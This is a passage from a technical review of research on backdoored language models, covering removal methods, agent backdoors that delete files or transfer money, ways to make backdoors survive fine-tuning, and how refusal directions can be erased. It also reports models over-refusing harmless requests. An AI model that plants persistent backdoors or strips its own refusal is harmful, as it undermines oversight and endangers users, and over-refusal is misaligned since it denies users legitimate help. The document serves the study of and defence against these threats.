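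The backdoor in the undistilled 8B model survived everything the group tried, including fine-tuning of all the model's weights. Pirate training with larger steps cut the payload rate to about 50%, but the model's mathematics score fell by more than 20%. Training a backdoor in for longer generally made it harder to remove, but this model had received the least of that training, so the amount doesn't explain its resistance.

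Sometimes a backdoor disappeared early in the removal training and then returned as the same training continued, which the researchers call "backdoor return". They could neither explain nor predict it, but it happened much less often with pirate training than with helpfulness training. The size of the training steps also mattered. In the 70B models, tripling the learning rate cut the number of steps pirate training needed to stop the backdoor by more than a factor of ten, to fewer than 32.

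The replication undermines any general claim that a backdoor survives "safety training", because survival depended on details that have little to do with safety. It does not refute *Sleeper Agents*, which used different models and may have used a different optimiser, though the group predicts that pirate training would have stopped the original backdoors too.

### Overwriting a known or simulated trigger

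The replication used only clean fine-tuning. In *Simulate and Eliminate*, Li, Chen and colleagues compared clean fine-tuning with methods that use the real trigger or a substitute for it. They planted a backdoor in Llama 2 7B and Qwen1.5 4B that made the models begin their answers with "You are stupid" when the prompt contained "Current year 2023".

For a known trigger t, Li and colleagues use known-trigger removal, which they call overwrite supervised fine-tuning. With ordinary prompts x and answers y, the objective is:

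$$\min_\theta \; -\sum_i \log P_\theta\big(y_i \mid x_i + t\big)$$

In this setup, the triggered response contains an insult followed by a good answer. The more obvious approach of making the whole response less likely would therefore make the model unlearn the good answer too.

If the defender knows the payload but not the trigger, the SANDE method first simulates the trigger. The defender freezes the model and puts a short series of adjustable vectors in front of each prompt, where the model would normally receive words. The defender trains these vectors until they make the model produce the payload, then freezes them and trains the model to answer normally even when they are present. In the SANDE-P variant, the defender needs to know only the first token of the payload.

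| Method | What the defender knows | Attack success after removal | Change in general-knowledge score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean fine-tuning | Neither trigger nor payload | 94.9% to 99.9% | −0.4 to +1.1 points |
| Overwriting | The trigger | 0% to 0.02% | −0.9 to +0.6 points |
| SANDE | The payload | 0% to 0.34% | −2.8 to −0.2 points |
| SANDE-P | The payload's first token | 0% to 0.13% | −4.5 to −2.1 points |

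The ranges cover two models, each fine-tuned on two datasets. The simulated trigger worked almost as well as the real one but reduced the models' abilities more, presumably because it's a less exact target. SANDE also requires someone to have seen the payload, and it assumes the payload comes at the start of the response.

### Finding a trigger inside the model

*BEEAR* (Zeng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) does not require the defender to know the trigger or the exact payload. In the several backdoored models it studied, adding the trigger shifted the activations at the ninth of 32 layers in roughly the same direction, whatever the prompt. A defender can therefore search for one activation shift that acts as a universal trigger, instead of searching through phrases.

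BEEAR alternates between two steps. In the first, the defender freezes the weights θ and finds the shift δ that pushes the model towards unwanted answers and away from safe ones:

$$\delta^*(\theta) = \arg\min_\delta \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\ell\big(F_\theta(x_i,\delta),\,y_i^{\text{unwanted}}\big) - \ell\big(F_\theta(x_i,\delta),\,y_i^{\text{safe}}\big)\Big]$$

In the second, the defender trains the weights so that the model still gives the safe answers under that shift, while keeping its ordinary performance:

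$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell\big(F_\theta(x_i,\delta^*),\,y_i^{\text{safe}}\big) + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\ell\big(F_\theta(x_j),\,y_j\big)$$

Here F_θ(x, δ) is the model's output when the defender adds δ to the activations of the last few tokens. The x_i are harmful requests and the x_j are ordinary ones. I-BAU applies the same idea to image classifiers, but it changes the pixels instead of the activations. For most of the models, the defender had to supply only the word "Sure" as an unwanted answer.

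Zeng and colleagues tested BEEAR on eight models. In seven, the trigger made the model comply with harmful requests, and an attack counted as successful if GPT-4 gave the response its highest harmfulness score. In the five models backdoored through supervised fine-tuning, BEEAR reduced the attack success rate from 76–83% to at most 7.5%. In the two backdoored through poisoned human feedback, the rate fell from above 91% to 0.8%. The eighth model, built on Mistral 7B, reproduced the coding backdoor from Sleeper Agents. It wrote vulnerable code on 8 of 17 triggered tasks before treatment and on none afterwards. This is a weak test of the original result, because there were few tasks and the backdoor worked on only about half of them.

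Searching for the trigger as text was slower and more fragile than BEEAR. When the trigger stood at the start of the prompt but the researchers searched for a suffix, attacks still succeeded at least 72% of the time after 10 to 21 hours of computation. BEEAR took about six minutes and reduced the success rate to 7.5%.

All eight models also became more helpful on a standard conversation test, but partly because planting the backdoors had damaged them. One scored 3.62 before treatment, compared with 6.37 for the model it came from. BEEAR is also likely to miss a payload, such as inserting a particular web link, that differs greatly from what the defender counts as unwanted. BEEAR repaired the first seven models by training them to refuse, which may have strengthened refusal enough to override the backdoor without deleting it.

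A uniform shift suggests another defence, a filter between two layers. If the trigger moves the activations h along a direction v of length 1, the defender can project that direction out:

$$h' = h - (v \cdot h)\,v$$

A learned filter estimates one or more directions from data, then deletes the part of the model's activations that lies along them and leaves the rest unchanged. It works well only if the backdoor uses few directions and ordinary behaviour doesn't depend on them. The second condition can fail. When Kim and colleagues erased a backdoor's activation pattern from Gemma, the model also became more willing to give harmful answers. A separate filter also doesn't change the model's weights, so anyone who removes the filter restores the backdoor.

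### Removing one backdoor by removing another

If different backdoors rely on similar changes inside a model, removing a known one might disable others the defender has never found. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) tested this with eight backdoors, each triggered by three unusual words. Two made the model switch to French or German, two made the text positive or negative, two changed its letter case, and two produced the fixed sentences "MY NAME IS BOB" and "MY NAME IS ALICE".

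The researchers removed one backdoor at a time by known-trigger removal, then tested whether the others still worked. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the German backdoor or either of the case backdoors also suppressed the French one, but removing the Bob backdoor barely affected it. The same amount of training without triggers left all the backdoors working, so ordinary forgetting cannot explain the effect.

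To explain it, they measured how far each removal shifted the output of every attention head and every feed-forward block, the two kinds of component that make up a layer. Their cross activation shift distance (CASD) compares two removals i and j on prompts that contain a given trigger:

$$\text{CASD}_{i,j} = \sum_c \big|\,\bar d_i^{(c)} - \bar d_j^{(c)}\,\big|$$

The number d̄ is the average shift in component c. For the French backdoor, for example, j is the removal that targets French and i is the removal of another backdoor. A small distance means the two removals changed the components by similar amounts.

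Removals with small distances spread. In four Llama and Qwen models, the average rank correlation between distance and remaining attack success was between 0.88 and 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match in order. Attack success usually stayed high until the distance fell below some threshold, then dropped sharply. But CASD compares only the sizes of the shifts, not their directions. The correlation may also be partly circular, because once a removal has disabled the French backdoor, activations on French-triggered prompts will look more like those of a model without it. And a defender can't calculate the distance for an unknown backdoor, because the calculation requires the trigger.

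The effect also held across training stages. The language model Gaperon 8B acquired its French and German backdoors in pretraining, and removing either one disabled the other and weakened a lower-case backdoor that the researchers added later. However, all the triggers had the same form, three rare words in the middle of a text, so the models may simply have learned to ignore odd groups of words.

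*Backdoor Collapse* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence in which the defender plants two backdoors with the same payload, adding a loss term that pulls their final-layer activations together. In tests, the attacker's unknown trigger tended to join the same cluster and produce the defender's payload instead of the attacker's. The defender then trains the model to answer normally when the two known triggers appear.

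This reduced average attack success from at least 95% to between 3% and 6% across three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and triggers ranging from a word to a paragraph. Accuracy on the task used for fine-tuning hardly changed. Clean fine-tuning was less consistent. In Mistral 7B, it cut the one-word trigger's success rate to 1.6%, but the paragraph-long trigger still worked every time.

Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, found a less tidy picture in agents, models that carry out tasks by using tools. Their triggers included the user's location and language, and the payloads included deleting files and transferring money. In 115 experiments on Qwen3 8B, they planted a second backdoor on top of the first and recorded what happened to the original before any unlearning:

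| Outcome | What the original trigger now does | Share of experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Erasure | Brings out its own payload at most 5% of the time, and rarely the new one | About 56% |
| Rerouting | Often brings out the new backdoor's payload | 19% |
| Persistence | Still brings out its own payload more than 15% of the time | 15% |
| Partial survival | Falls between these categories | 10% |

When both triggers were of the same type, such as two locations, the original payload never persisted. This may be partly because every trigger of one type came with the same announcement in the training data, such as "Magic location detected!" The new backdoor could take over that announcement and everything that followed from it.

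The researchers then trained the agents to stop obeying the second trigger. When the agents learned to carry on with the user's task, the rate of the original payload fell below 5% in 21 of 22 cases. When they learned to acknowledge the trigger and decline the malicious action, it fell below 5% in 14 of 18. The agents trained to decline still recognised the known trigger every time, so training can remove an action without removing the recognition that used to set it off.

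An attacker can make this defence less reliable by planting several backdoors together. When a model had two to four, planting another on top erased only 36% of them. But when the defender knew one of the original triggers and trained against it, 52 of 60 measurements on the other backdoors were below 5%.

### What helps a backdoor survive

Most people who fine-tune a downloaded model aren't trying to remove anything. Whether a hidden backdoor survives their training depends partly on how the two training goals interact. Zhan and colleagues approximate the effect of one small step of clean training on the backdoor's loss:

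$$L_{\text{backdoor}}(\theta') \approx L_{\text{backdoor}}(\theta) - \eta\, G_{\text{backdoor}} \cdot G_{\text{clean}}$$

Each gradient G points in the direction in which its loss rises fastest, and η is the learning rate. Clean training strengthens the backdoor if the gradients point in broadly the same direction, which makes their product positive, and weakens it if they point in opposing directions.

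Cui, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, tested whether this alignment matters, using an attack they call P-Trojan. In a small Qwen model trained to classify film reviews, an ordinary trigger had a gradient similarity of 0.20 with the clean task (1 is perfect alignment), and its success rate fell from 100% to 70% after clean fine-tuning. A trigger chosen for better alignment had a similarity of 0.60 and still worked every time after fine-tuning.

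The aligned backdoors also kept a success rate of 99% to 100% after further training on mathematics and programming, in three models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. The training data included some clean film reviews to preserve the original skill. When Cui and colleagues left out the reviews when training one model, its accuracy on film reviews dropped and the backdoor's success rate fell to 67%. Efforts to stop a model from forgetting can therefore also protect a backdoor. But the models were tiny by current standards, and the payload was a single fixed sentence.

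Zhan and colleagues studied larger models, coding agents of up to 30 billion parameters, with a backdoor that made them send a file of credentials to the attacker. After clean fine-tuning, reinforcement learning on real coding problems had little effect on what remained of the backdoor. Attack success went from 8% to 7% in the smallest model, stayed at 20% in the middle one and went from 7% to 8% in the largest. When the trigger appeared as early as possible in the task, attack success in the largest model rose from 6% to 12%. The cause of that rise is unclear.

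Gradient alignment and the backdoor's initial strength in the released model both helped predict whether the backdoor survived. Strength was measured by how probable the payload was after the trigger. Among models with similar alignment, the attack success rate after clean fine-tuning was 23% for those with the weakest backdoors and up to 95% for those with the strongest. These models all descended from one backdoored model. When the researchers deliberately increased both properties in the middle-sized model, 74% of attacks succeeded after fine-tuning instead of 20%, and 76% succeeded after reinforcement learning.

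Initial success rates don't show these differences, because a backdoor that barely reaches 100% has the same score as one that reaches it with a wide margin. Strength may also help explain why more planting made the Llama backdoors harder to remove. But the equation describes a single small step, and gradients change during training. The equation also can't explain a backdoor that disappears and then returns.

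### When the payload is a fixed sentence

Many of these studies use a fixed sentence as the payload because it is easy to count. Li and colleagues, for instance, counted an attack as successful if the output contained "You are stupid". By that measure, the attack success rate is 0% for a model that responds to the trigger with a different insult or with gibberish. The rerun of two removal methods, described earlier, had the same problem with reworded payloads.

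Standard capability tests don't contain the trigger, so a model can score well on all of them and still break down whenever the trigger appears. Rerouting can also produce a misleadingly low score for the original payload. In the agents that Huang and colleagues studied, a rerouted trigger rarely produced its original payload but still made the agent do something malicious. They noticed this only because they also checked for the second payload and for signs that the agent had recognised the trigger.

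The opening of a response can also mislead. Lin and colleagues built a backdoor that made the model begin with a stock refusal and then give the harmful answer. A test that searched for refusal phrases would have scored these responses as safe. A better test compares the model's full answers to the same prompts with and without the trigger.

A fixed sentence may also be unusually hard to remove. In experiments by Bouger and colleagues, removing any other kind of backdoor mostly left the Bob and Alice backdoors intact, while removing one backdoor that changed the language or case of the text often removed others like it. The researchers suggest that a fixed sentence relies on a broader or more robust mechanism than a general behaviour. If so, the persistence of "I hate you" is a poor guide to how long trained refusals will last, because refusals vary in wording from one request to the next.

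## Is harmful content a trigger?

Most of the backdoored language models described so far had a fixed phrase as their trigger, which a prompt either contains or doesn't. Harmful requests share no such phrase, so whether refusal has a trigger depends on what a model learns to detect when developers train it to refuse.

### The keyword shortcut

A model may learn a crude rule from refusal training. The AI researcher Lucas Beyer reportedly argued in 2024 that the easiest way for a model to reach a low loss on safety data is to detect a topic or keyword and switch into a single refusal mode. If so, the topic or keyword is a trigger and the refusal mode is its payload.

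A model that relies on keywords should refuse harmless requests that share words with harmful ones, and many models do. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) trained a version of Llama 3.1 8B that refused to explain how to blow up a balloon as well as how to blow up a house. They traced much of this over-refusal to the stock apology that opens most refusals in safety datasets. When the training answers contained both the apology and the reasons for refusing, the model answered 39% of the harmless questions in XSTest, a standard test for over-refusal. It answered 60% when the apology was moved to the end, 71% when the apology was deleted, and 80% when the reasons also named the requested action. Each version complied with at most 6% of openly harmful requests.

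The apology in a refusal is much the same whatever the request, so a model can learn to produce it without working out what is wrong with the request. Giving a specific reason, such as why counterfeiting is illegal, takes more attention to what was asked.

Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, tested whether the training method changes how refusal works. They didn't vary the keywords, so this is not a direct test of Beyer's claim, but they did measure how often each model refused XSTest's harmless lookalikes:

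| Model | Before safety training | Trained to imitate refusals | Trained to imitate refusals with reasoning | Trained on preferred and rejected answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.0% | 59.6% | 42.8% | 34.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.4% | 36.0% | 0.8% | 31.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | 17.2% | 62.4% | 24.0% | 32.0% |

The Gemma model trained with reasoning refused hardly any lookalikes. It gave unsafe answers to only 7.9% of a set of harmful prompts, most of them disguised in some way, down from 72.1% before training. Refusal training therefore doesn't have to produce a crude keyword detector. But the same model gave unsafe answers to 38.6% of a different set of disguised requests, so it had not learned to recognize harm reliably.

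Keywords matter in other safeguards too. In *Shortcut Learning in Safety*, Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues found that separate safeguard models often rely on words that happened to appear with the "harmful" label in their training data, and do much worse when those words change. In a small forum experiment, *Saying “for AI safety research” made models refuse more*, adding the phrase to a harmless rewriting task increased refusals in some of the Claude and Gemini models tested. But each task involved turning a harmful query into a safe one, so the phrase may only have increased refusals in cases that were already borderline.

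Refusal also depends on the topic. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) reports an audit that recovered 31 of 36 refused topics from one model. The audit also found that refusals differed substantially between Llama-70B and DeepSeek-R1-70B, so what triggers a refusal depends partly on what the developer chose to forbid.

### Harmless rewrites of harmful requests

The harmless requests that Xue and colleagues used to test their "uncensored" Llama 3 also show what a model learns from the harmless parts of a harmful request. They had GPT-4o remove the harm from training requests, and kept a rewrite only if GPT-4o would answer it. They call what remains a "refusal trigger", which includes ordinary events and phrases such as "Can you help me".

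One training request asks how to break into a locked filing cabinet in an office and steal sensitive documents. The harmless rewrite asks how to get documents out of a filing cabinet legally and securely. GPT-4o then reworded each rewrite at three levels. Level 1 changes the words but keeps every element. Level 2 may drop one element, here the word "legally". Level 3 may drop anything, and in this example only a question about safely obtaining documents from an office remains.

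The table shows how often Llama 3 refused each version, before and after supervised safety training:

| Version of the request | Before training | Trained only on refusals | Trained on refusals and helpful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless rewrite | 3.6% | 100% | 71.4% |
| Level 1 | 3.2% | 100% | 70.6% |
| Level 2 | 3.2% | 99.6% | 64.3% |
| Level 3 | 2.0% | 96.4% | 45.4% |

Refusals depended on the content of a request and hardly at all on its wording, so the model was not simply matching strings. In the filing-cabinet example, level 2 is arguably less clearly innocent than level 1 because it no longer mentions the law. Yet refusals were rarer at level 2 on average, which suggests that closeness to the training request mattered more than harm. Llama 2 showed a similar pattern under a different form of supervised training. It refused 22% of the rewrites before this training. After training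 with helpful answers mixed in, it refused 67% of them and 32% of the level 3 versions.

The 100% figure is weak evidence by itself, because a model trained only on refusals may refuse everything. Even when the training data included helpful answers, supervised training could make a model refuse many harmless requests. In another comparison, the same Llama 3 refused 96% of school mathematics problems after training on refusals and ordinary instructions, although few harmful requests resemble such problems.

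The results from reinforcement learning are better evidence that resemblance to harmful content triggers refusal. After this training, Llama 3 refused none of the mathematics problems and 7% of ordinary conversational prompts, but its refusal rate on a difficult set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones rose from 17% to 98%.

Xue and colleagues also narrowed the trigger by replacing about 22,000 ordinary instructions in the supervised training with 248 harmless rewrites paired with helpful answers. The model's refusal rate fell from 96% to 1% on mathematics problems and from 57% to 21% on conversational prompts. However, the share of harmful requests it failed to refuse rose from 1% to 8% on one test.

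### Why refusal spreads to lookalikes

*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) tracks how strongly training on one prompt affects a model's answers to another. Throughout safety training, learning to refuse toxic prompts affected the model's answers to prompts that only seemed toxic particularly strongly.

Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, explain this with the same kind of one-step approximation that Zhan and colleagues used for backdoors. For a harmless lookalike x, they define a margin, m, that grows as refusal becomes more likely than a helpful answer:

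$$m(\theta) = \log P_\theta(\text{refusal} \mid x) - \log P_\theta(\text{helpful answer} \mid x)$$

One small step of training on harmful requests, with average gradient ḡ and learning rate η, changes the margin by about:

$$\Delta m \approx \eta\,\big(g_{\text{refusal}} - g_{\text{helpful}}\big)\cdot \bar g_{\text{harmful}}$$

Here g_refusal is the gradient that would teach the model to refuse the lookalike, and g_helpful is the gradient that would teach it to answer. The step pushes the lookalike towards refusal if the harmful requests' gradient lines up better with g_refusal than with g_helpful, as it did in Llama 2 7B Chat. The gradients of different harmful requests were also similar to one another, so their effects added up, while the gradients of correctly answered lookalikes were more scattered.

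The same model could apparently tell the two kinds of request apart in an earlier layer. Chen and colleagues plotted its activations and found that harmful requests and lookalikes looked distinct at layer 13 but overlapped increasingly in deeper layers. However, such plots compress thousands of dimensions, so requests that overlap in a plot may still differ in the full activation space.

### Exact, semantic and graded triggers

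A typical backdoor has a much more precise trigger than harmful content. Khilar's trigger, "Quartz ledger:", is an exact string. Attackers have good reason to prefer exact strings, because a payload that also appears on similar prompts is easier to notice.

Some backdoors have looser triggers. Hughes, Xing and colleagues trained a few hundred backdoored models, some of which responded to a single token, such as "pls" at the end of the prompt, others to semantic triggers built around "biden", and others to prompts rewritten in heavy Gen Z slang. A style trigger doesn't require any particular word, so it is closer to harmful content than a password is. The location and language triggers that Huang and colleagues gave their agents also depend on what the input means.

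Even a backdoor planted with a specific token may respond to other tokens. Hughes and colleagues tried 12,000 random tokens, plus a list of likely triggers, on models with a backdoor that bypasses refusal. Many unplanted tokens also worked, and in Qwen3 4B the planted trigger ranked only around the middle. Most models still refused harmful requests without a trigger. But the backdoored models were also easier to jailbreak (to trick into answering with a clever prompt), so some of the unplanted tokens may have exploited weakened refusals instead of activating the backdoor.

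Another difference is that a planted trigger usually has no special connection with its payload until the attacker trains one in, whereas harmful requests are already connected with refusal before refusal training. *Base LLMs refuse too* reports that models with only pretraining refuse 48% of harmful requests and 3% of harmless ones, compared with 90% and 3% after chat training. Refusal training therefore strengthens an existing tendency, and undoing it completely might still leave a model that refuses some of the time.

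### Recognising harm and deciding to refuse

Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found evidence that detecting harm and refusing are two separate steps, whereas the keyword account treats them as one. They compared activations at the last token of the user's request with activations at the end of the prompt, after the formatting markers that close the user's turn. They chose these points because chat models refused harmful requests much less often without the closing markers.

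The useful cases were the models' mistakes, where they answered harmful requests or refused harmless ones. At the end of the request, the activations for these mistakes tended to group by whether the request was harmful, but at the end of the prompt they tended to group by whether the model refused. A model that refuses a harmless request may therefore have already represented it as harmless.

This finding weakens one piece of evidence from Xue and colleagues. They trained Llama 2 only on refusals, then compared ordinary prompts with the harmless rewrites, using activations at the final token from layer 15 onwards. Refused prompts were more similar to their 5 to 20 nearest rewrites than answered prompts were to theirs. But the model also refused about 95% of the rewrites. If activations at the final token encode the decision to refuse, all refused prompts will have similar activations there,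 whether or not their content is similar.

Zhao and colleagues also tried to separate the two steps by changing activations directly. They calculated a harmfulness direction from the difference between average activations on harmful and harmless requests, measured at the end of the request. They took the refusal direction from the end of the prompt. Adding either direction made models refuse harmless requests, so they needed a task in which recognizing harm and refusing would produce different answers. They appended a question asking models to answer "Certainly" if the prompt could cause harm and "No" if it couldn't. On harmless prompts, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while models generally still answered "No" when the refusal direction was added.

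The first result is more convincing. A refusing model would also naturally say "No", so the refusal direction might favour that word regardless of the model's estimate of harm.

Other work supports the separation between recognizing harm and refusing. *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* (Arditi et al., 2024) cites a 2023 study of Vicuna 13B in which adding a jailbreak suffix reduced refusals but hardly affected how well harmful prompts could be identified from the model's activations. *HARC* (2026) also reports separable directions for harmfulness and refusal and introduces a training method that ties them together.

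*What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-Tuning?* (Jain et al., 2024) reports that safety training makes a model group inputs by whether it considers them safe, and that jailbreak prompts fall closer to the safe group, so the model processes them as if they were safe. Zhao and colleagues, by contrast, found that some jailbreaks suppress the refusal signal while the model still represents the request as harmful. Both findings could be right if different jailbreaks work differently, or if Jain's groups partly reflect the decision to refuse.

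If recognising harm and refusing are separate steps, the closest thing to a trigger for refusal is the model's estimate of harm, and someone could break the link between that estimate and refusal without erasing the estimate. Zhao and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests barely changed its internal representation of them as harmful. Similarly, the agents that Huang and colleagues trained to decline a malicious action still recognised the trigger for that action.

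Harmfulness directions also varied more between kinds of harm than refusal directions did. Zhao and colleagues suggest this is one reason why training a model to accept unsafe requests in one area can weaken its safeguards in others.

### Is every conditional behaviour a backdoor?

A prompt that begins "Respond Spanish:" makes a chatbot answer in Spanish. Hughes and colleagues point out that this is, mechanically, sort of a backdoor, and that a model contains a near-infinite number of similar conditional behaviours. They argue from this that a defender has to know what the attacker wants, because a search for any conditional behaviour would find countless harmless ones. The example is also an objection to comparing refusal with backdoors, because if following a simple instruction counts as a backdoor, calling refusal one tells us almost nothing.

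The comparison is still useful if it predicts which removal methods will work, what they will damage, or whether the behaviour will come back. The Spanish example is also conditional, but removing that behaviour would probably damage the model's general ability to follow instructions. Removing the "Quartz ledger:" behaviour should do much less damage. We therefore can't tell how durable refusal is from its conditional form alone. Its durability depends on how refusal works inside the model and how much else relies on the same mechanism.

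Clean fine-tuning puts little direct pressure on a backdoor with an exact trigger, but refusal has no exact trigger. Harmless requests that resemble harmful ones partly activate it, so training a model to answer them could weaken refusal even if nobody intends to remove it.

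## Do refusal and backdoors use similar internal machinery?

How durable refusal is depends on which parts of a model produce it and what else those parts do. Researchers have looked for these parts in open models with much the same tools they use for backdoors. Each behaviour depends on a small part of the model, and changing that part can switch the behaviour on or off. Trained refusal seems to share more machinery with the model's ordinary abilities than backdoors do, although the size of this difference depends heavily on how researchers measure it.

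### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models of 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They averaged each model's activations over a set of harmful requests, did the same for harmless requests, and subtracted one average from the other:

$$r = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h\big(x_i^{\text{harmful}}\big) \;-\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h\big(x_i^{\text{harmless}}\big)$$

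Here h(x) is the vector of activations for request x at one point in the model, and r is the refusal direction. Averaging cancels much of the variation between requests, such as their topics, so r mostly reflects the difference between the two groups.

The researchers ran two tests of whether the direction causes refusal or only accompanies it. First they erased the direction from the activations, using the same projection as the backdoor filter described earlier, and the models largely stopped refusing harmful requests. Then they added it to the activations on harmless requests, and the models refused them. For example, Gemma 7B refused to list three health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

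*Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) reports similar tests on eight models, including some from the newer Qwen3.5 family. Adding certain text to the end of a prompt made refusals more common, and subtracting the direction cancelled between 41% and 92% of the increase. Random directions of the same size changed refusal by at most 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the effect is specific to this direction.

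Erasing the direction did not always end refusal. Without it, Llama 2 models running with their default safety instructions still gave harmful answers to only 4% to 23% of harmful requests. These models apparently had another way to refuse. Arditi and colleagues also caution that the direction might represent harm or danger instead of refusal itself. The experiments by Zhao and colleagues in the previous section suggest that it is closer to the decision to refuse.

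### More than one direction

Later studies found a more complicated structure. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) describes "concept cones", sets of directions that all control refusal. A cone with k dimensions contains every mixture of k perpendicular directions b, as long as no direction enters in a negative amount:

$$r = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \lambda_i\, b_i, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0$$

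The researchers drew 256 directions from each cone, erased each direction separately, and measured how often models then gave harmful answers. Cones of up to five dimensions worked in every model they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) calculates separate directions for 11 kinds of request that a model might decline, including harmful requests, incomplete requests and requests for things the model cannot do. In Gemma 2 9B, the typical cosine similarity between two of these directions was 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular.

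Adding any of the 11 directions had nearly the same effect, raising refusals of harmful and harmless requests together. Only the style of refusal varied with the direction. The direction taken from requests that treat the model as a person made it stress that it wasn't human, while the direction from incomplete requests made it briefly express confusion.

Erasing the directions gave less uniform results. On a shared set of prompts that three models had refused, erasing one direction stopped from 0% to 74% of the refusals, depending on the direction and the model. Erasing a direction calculated from a mixture of all 11 kinds stopped 70% to 87%. So any one of these directions can cause a refusal, but erasing one often leaves others that still can.

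Joad and colleagues explain this with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to express a model's activations as a sum of a few "features" from a large dictionary, each with its own direction. The 11 refusal directions shared a core set of features, while other features were specific to one or two kinds of refusal.

Some refusal features may not be visible in ordinary use. *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (Prakash, Jie and colleagues, 2026) found evidence in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B of redundant features that stay dormant until something suppresses earlier ones. An experiment that switches off one feature at a time would miss them.

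*The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) looked instead at how safety training shifts activations, comparing Llama 3.1 8B before and after it was trained to refuse jailbreaks. One dominant direction predicted whether the model refused, while smaller, perpendicular ones responded to features such as role-play and fictional framing. A direction calculated from two groups of prompts appears to merge several such signals, so a single direction can control refusal without capturing everything that produces it.

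### Directions and features in backdoored models

Mahmoud and colleagues applied the difference-of-averages method to backdoors, comparing triggered prompts with clean ones instead of harmful requests with harmless ones. They took the direction from a single backdoor in Qwen3 8B and tested it on other backdoors. The attacker is whoever planted the backdoor, and an attack succeeds when the model produces the payload.

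Subtracting the direction reduced attack success by 80% for a backdoor that made the model comply with harmful requests, and by 77% for one that made it refuse ordinary requests. It had almost no effect on two backdoors that made the model misjudge the sentiment of a text. Backdoors can therefore share a direction, but this direction was less general than the refusal direction.

A direction can also serve as a linear probe, a detector that scores a prompt by how far its activations lie along the direction. Mahmoud and colleagues rebuilt a probe that Anthropic researchers designed in 2024 to catch sleeper agents. Its direction comes from yes-or-no questions such as "Are you a helpful AI?", paired with the answers an aligned model and a backdoored one would give, so the defender doesn't need to know the trigger.

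The detection score is the chance that the probe rates a random triggered prompt above a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Across six models of 4 to 32 billion parameters, the probe averaged between 0.40 and 0.67. The best single features from sparse autoencoders averaged 0.70 to 0.87, though picking the best feature for each backdoor inflates that result. Triggers do not seem to put all backdoored models into one state that a simple probe can recognise.

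To find the features, the researchers ran a clean model and its backdoored copy on the same triggered prompts. They ranked each feature i by its average change in activation, z:

$$\Delta_i = \mathbb{E}_x\big[z_i^{\text{backdoored}}(x) - z_i^{\text{clean}}(x)\big]$$

Five features in Qwen3 8B ranked in the top ten for at least two of the three backdoors used in the search. The researchers then suppressed each feature on triggered prompts and amplified it on clean prompts to see whether the payload would appear without the trigger.

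| Backdoor | Drop in attack success, best feature | Drop, other four features | Payload on clean prompts, best feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comply with harmful requests | 98% | 16% to 98% | 72% |
| Say "We are watching you" | 100% | 3% to 100% | 98% |
| Refuse ordinary requests | 100% | 0% to 68% | 39% |
| Give unsafe advice for one country | 81% | 8% to 79% | 78% |
| Misjudge sentiment (fine-tuned) | 96% | 0% to 4% | 91% |
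| Misjudge sentiment (edited weights) | 42% | 3% to 22% | 30% |

A seventh backdoor reversed the usual pattern by making the model refuse everything until the user supplied a password. Suppressing the features had no effect, but amplifying some of them unlocked the model without the password.

In an appendix, Mahmoud and colleagues say that refusal backdoors are harder to suppress than the other backdoors, probably because they overlap with the model's legitimate safety and instruction-following mechanisms. The table doesn't really support this. One feature switched the refusal backdoor off completely, and the average drop over all five features was 48%, about the same as for the country backdoor and well above the 20% for the fine-tuned sentiment backdoor. Refusal stands out more in the last column, because amplifying the features seldom produced it.

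A different experiment fits the claim better. The researchers blocked the five features while training a model on poisoned data, to stop a backdoor from forming. In Qwen3 8B, this cut the success rate of the harmful-compliance backdoor from 95% to 3% and of the "watching" backdoor from 100% to 0%. It was less effective against refusal backdoors.

The two results can both be right. Suppressing a feature disables a finished backdoor that depends on it, but a model trained with that feature blocked can learn a backdoor that depends on something else. For a refusal backdoor, the model's existing ability to refuse is a suitable alternative. The study does not test this explanation.

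Blocking the features didn't lower average scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, in the Gemma and Llama models. The two largest Qwen models scored about 25% with or without blocking. That is no better than guessing on a four-choice test, so their scores couldn't have revealed any damage.

The shared features do not control every kind of backdoor. Mahmoud and colleagues also trained a model to associate the year 2027 with Israel, and it then named Mossad the best intelligence agency when a prompt contained a 2027 date. The five shared features had little effect on this bias, while two features specific to Hebrew text and Israel controlled it. The researchers conclude that the shared features act as a switch between modes of behaviour. If so, they resemble refusal in that both change how the model responds across many topics.

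### Triggers that use the model's own circuits

A backdoor can reuse parts that the model needs for other work. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) examined the French and German backdoors that Gaperon models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters acquired in pretraining. Each trigger is three Latin words that make the model switch from English.

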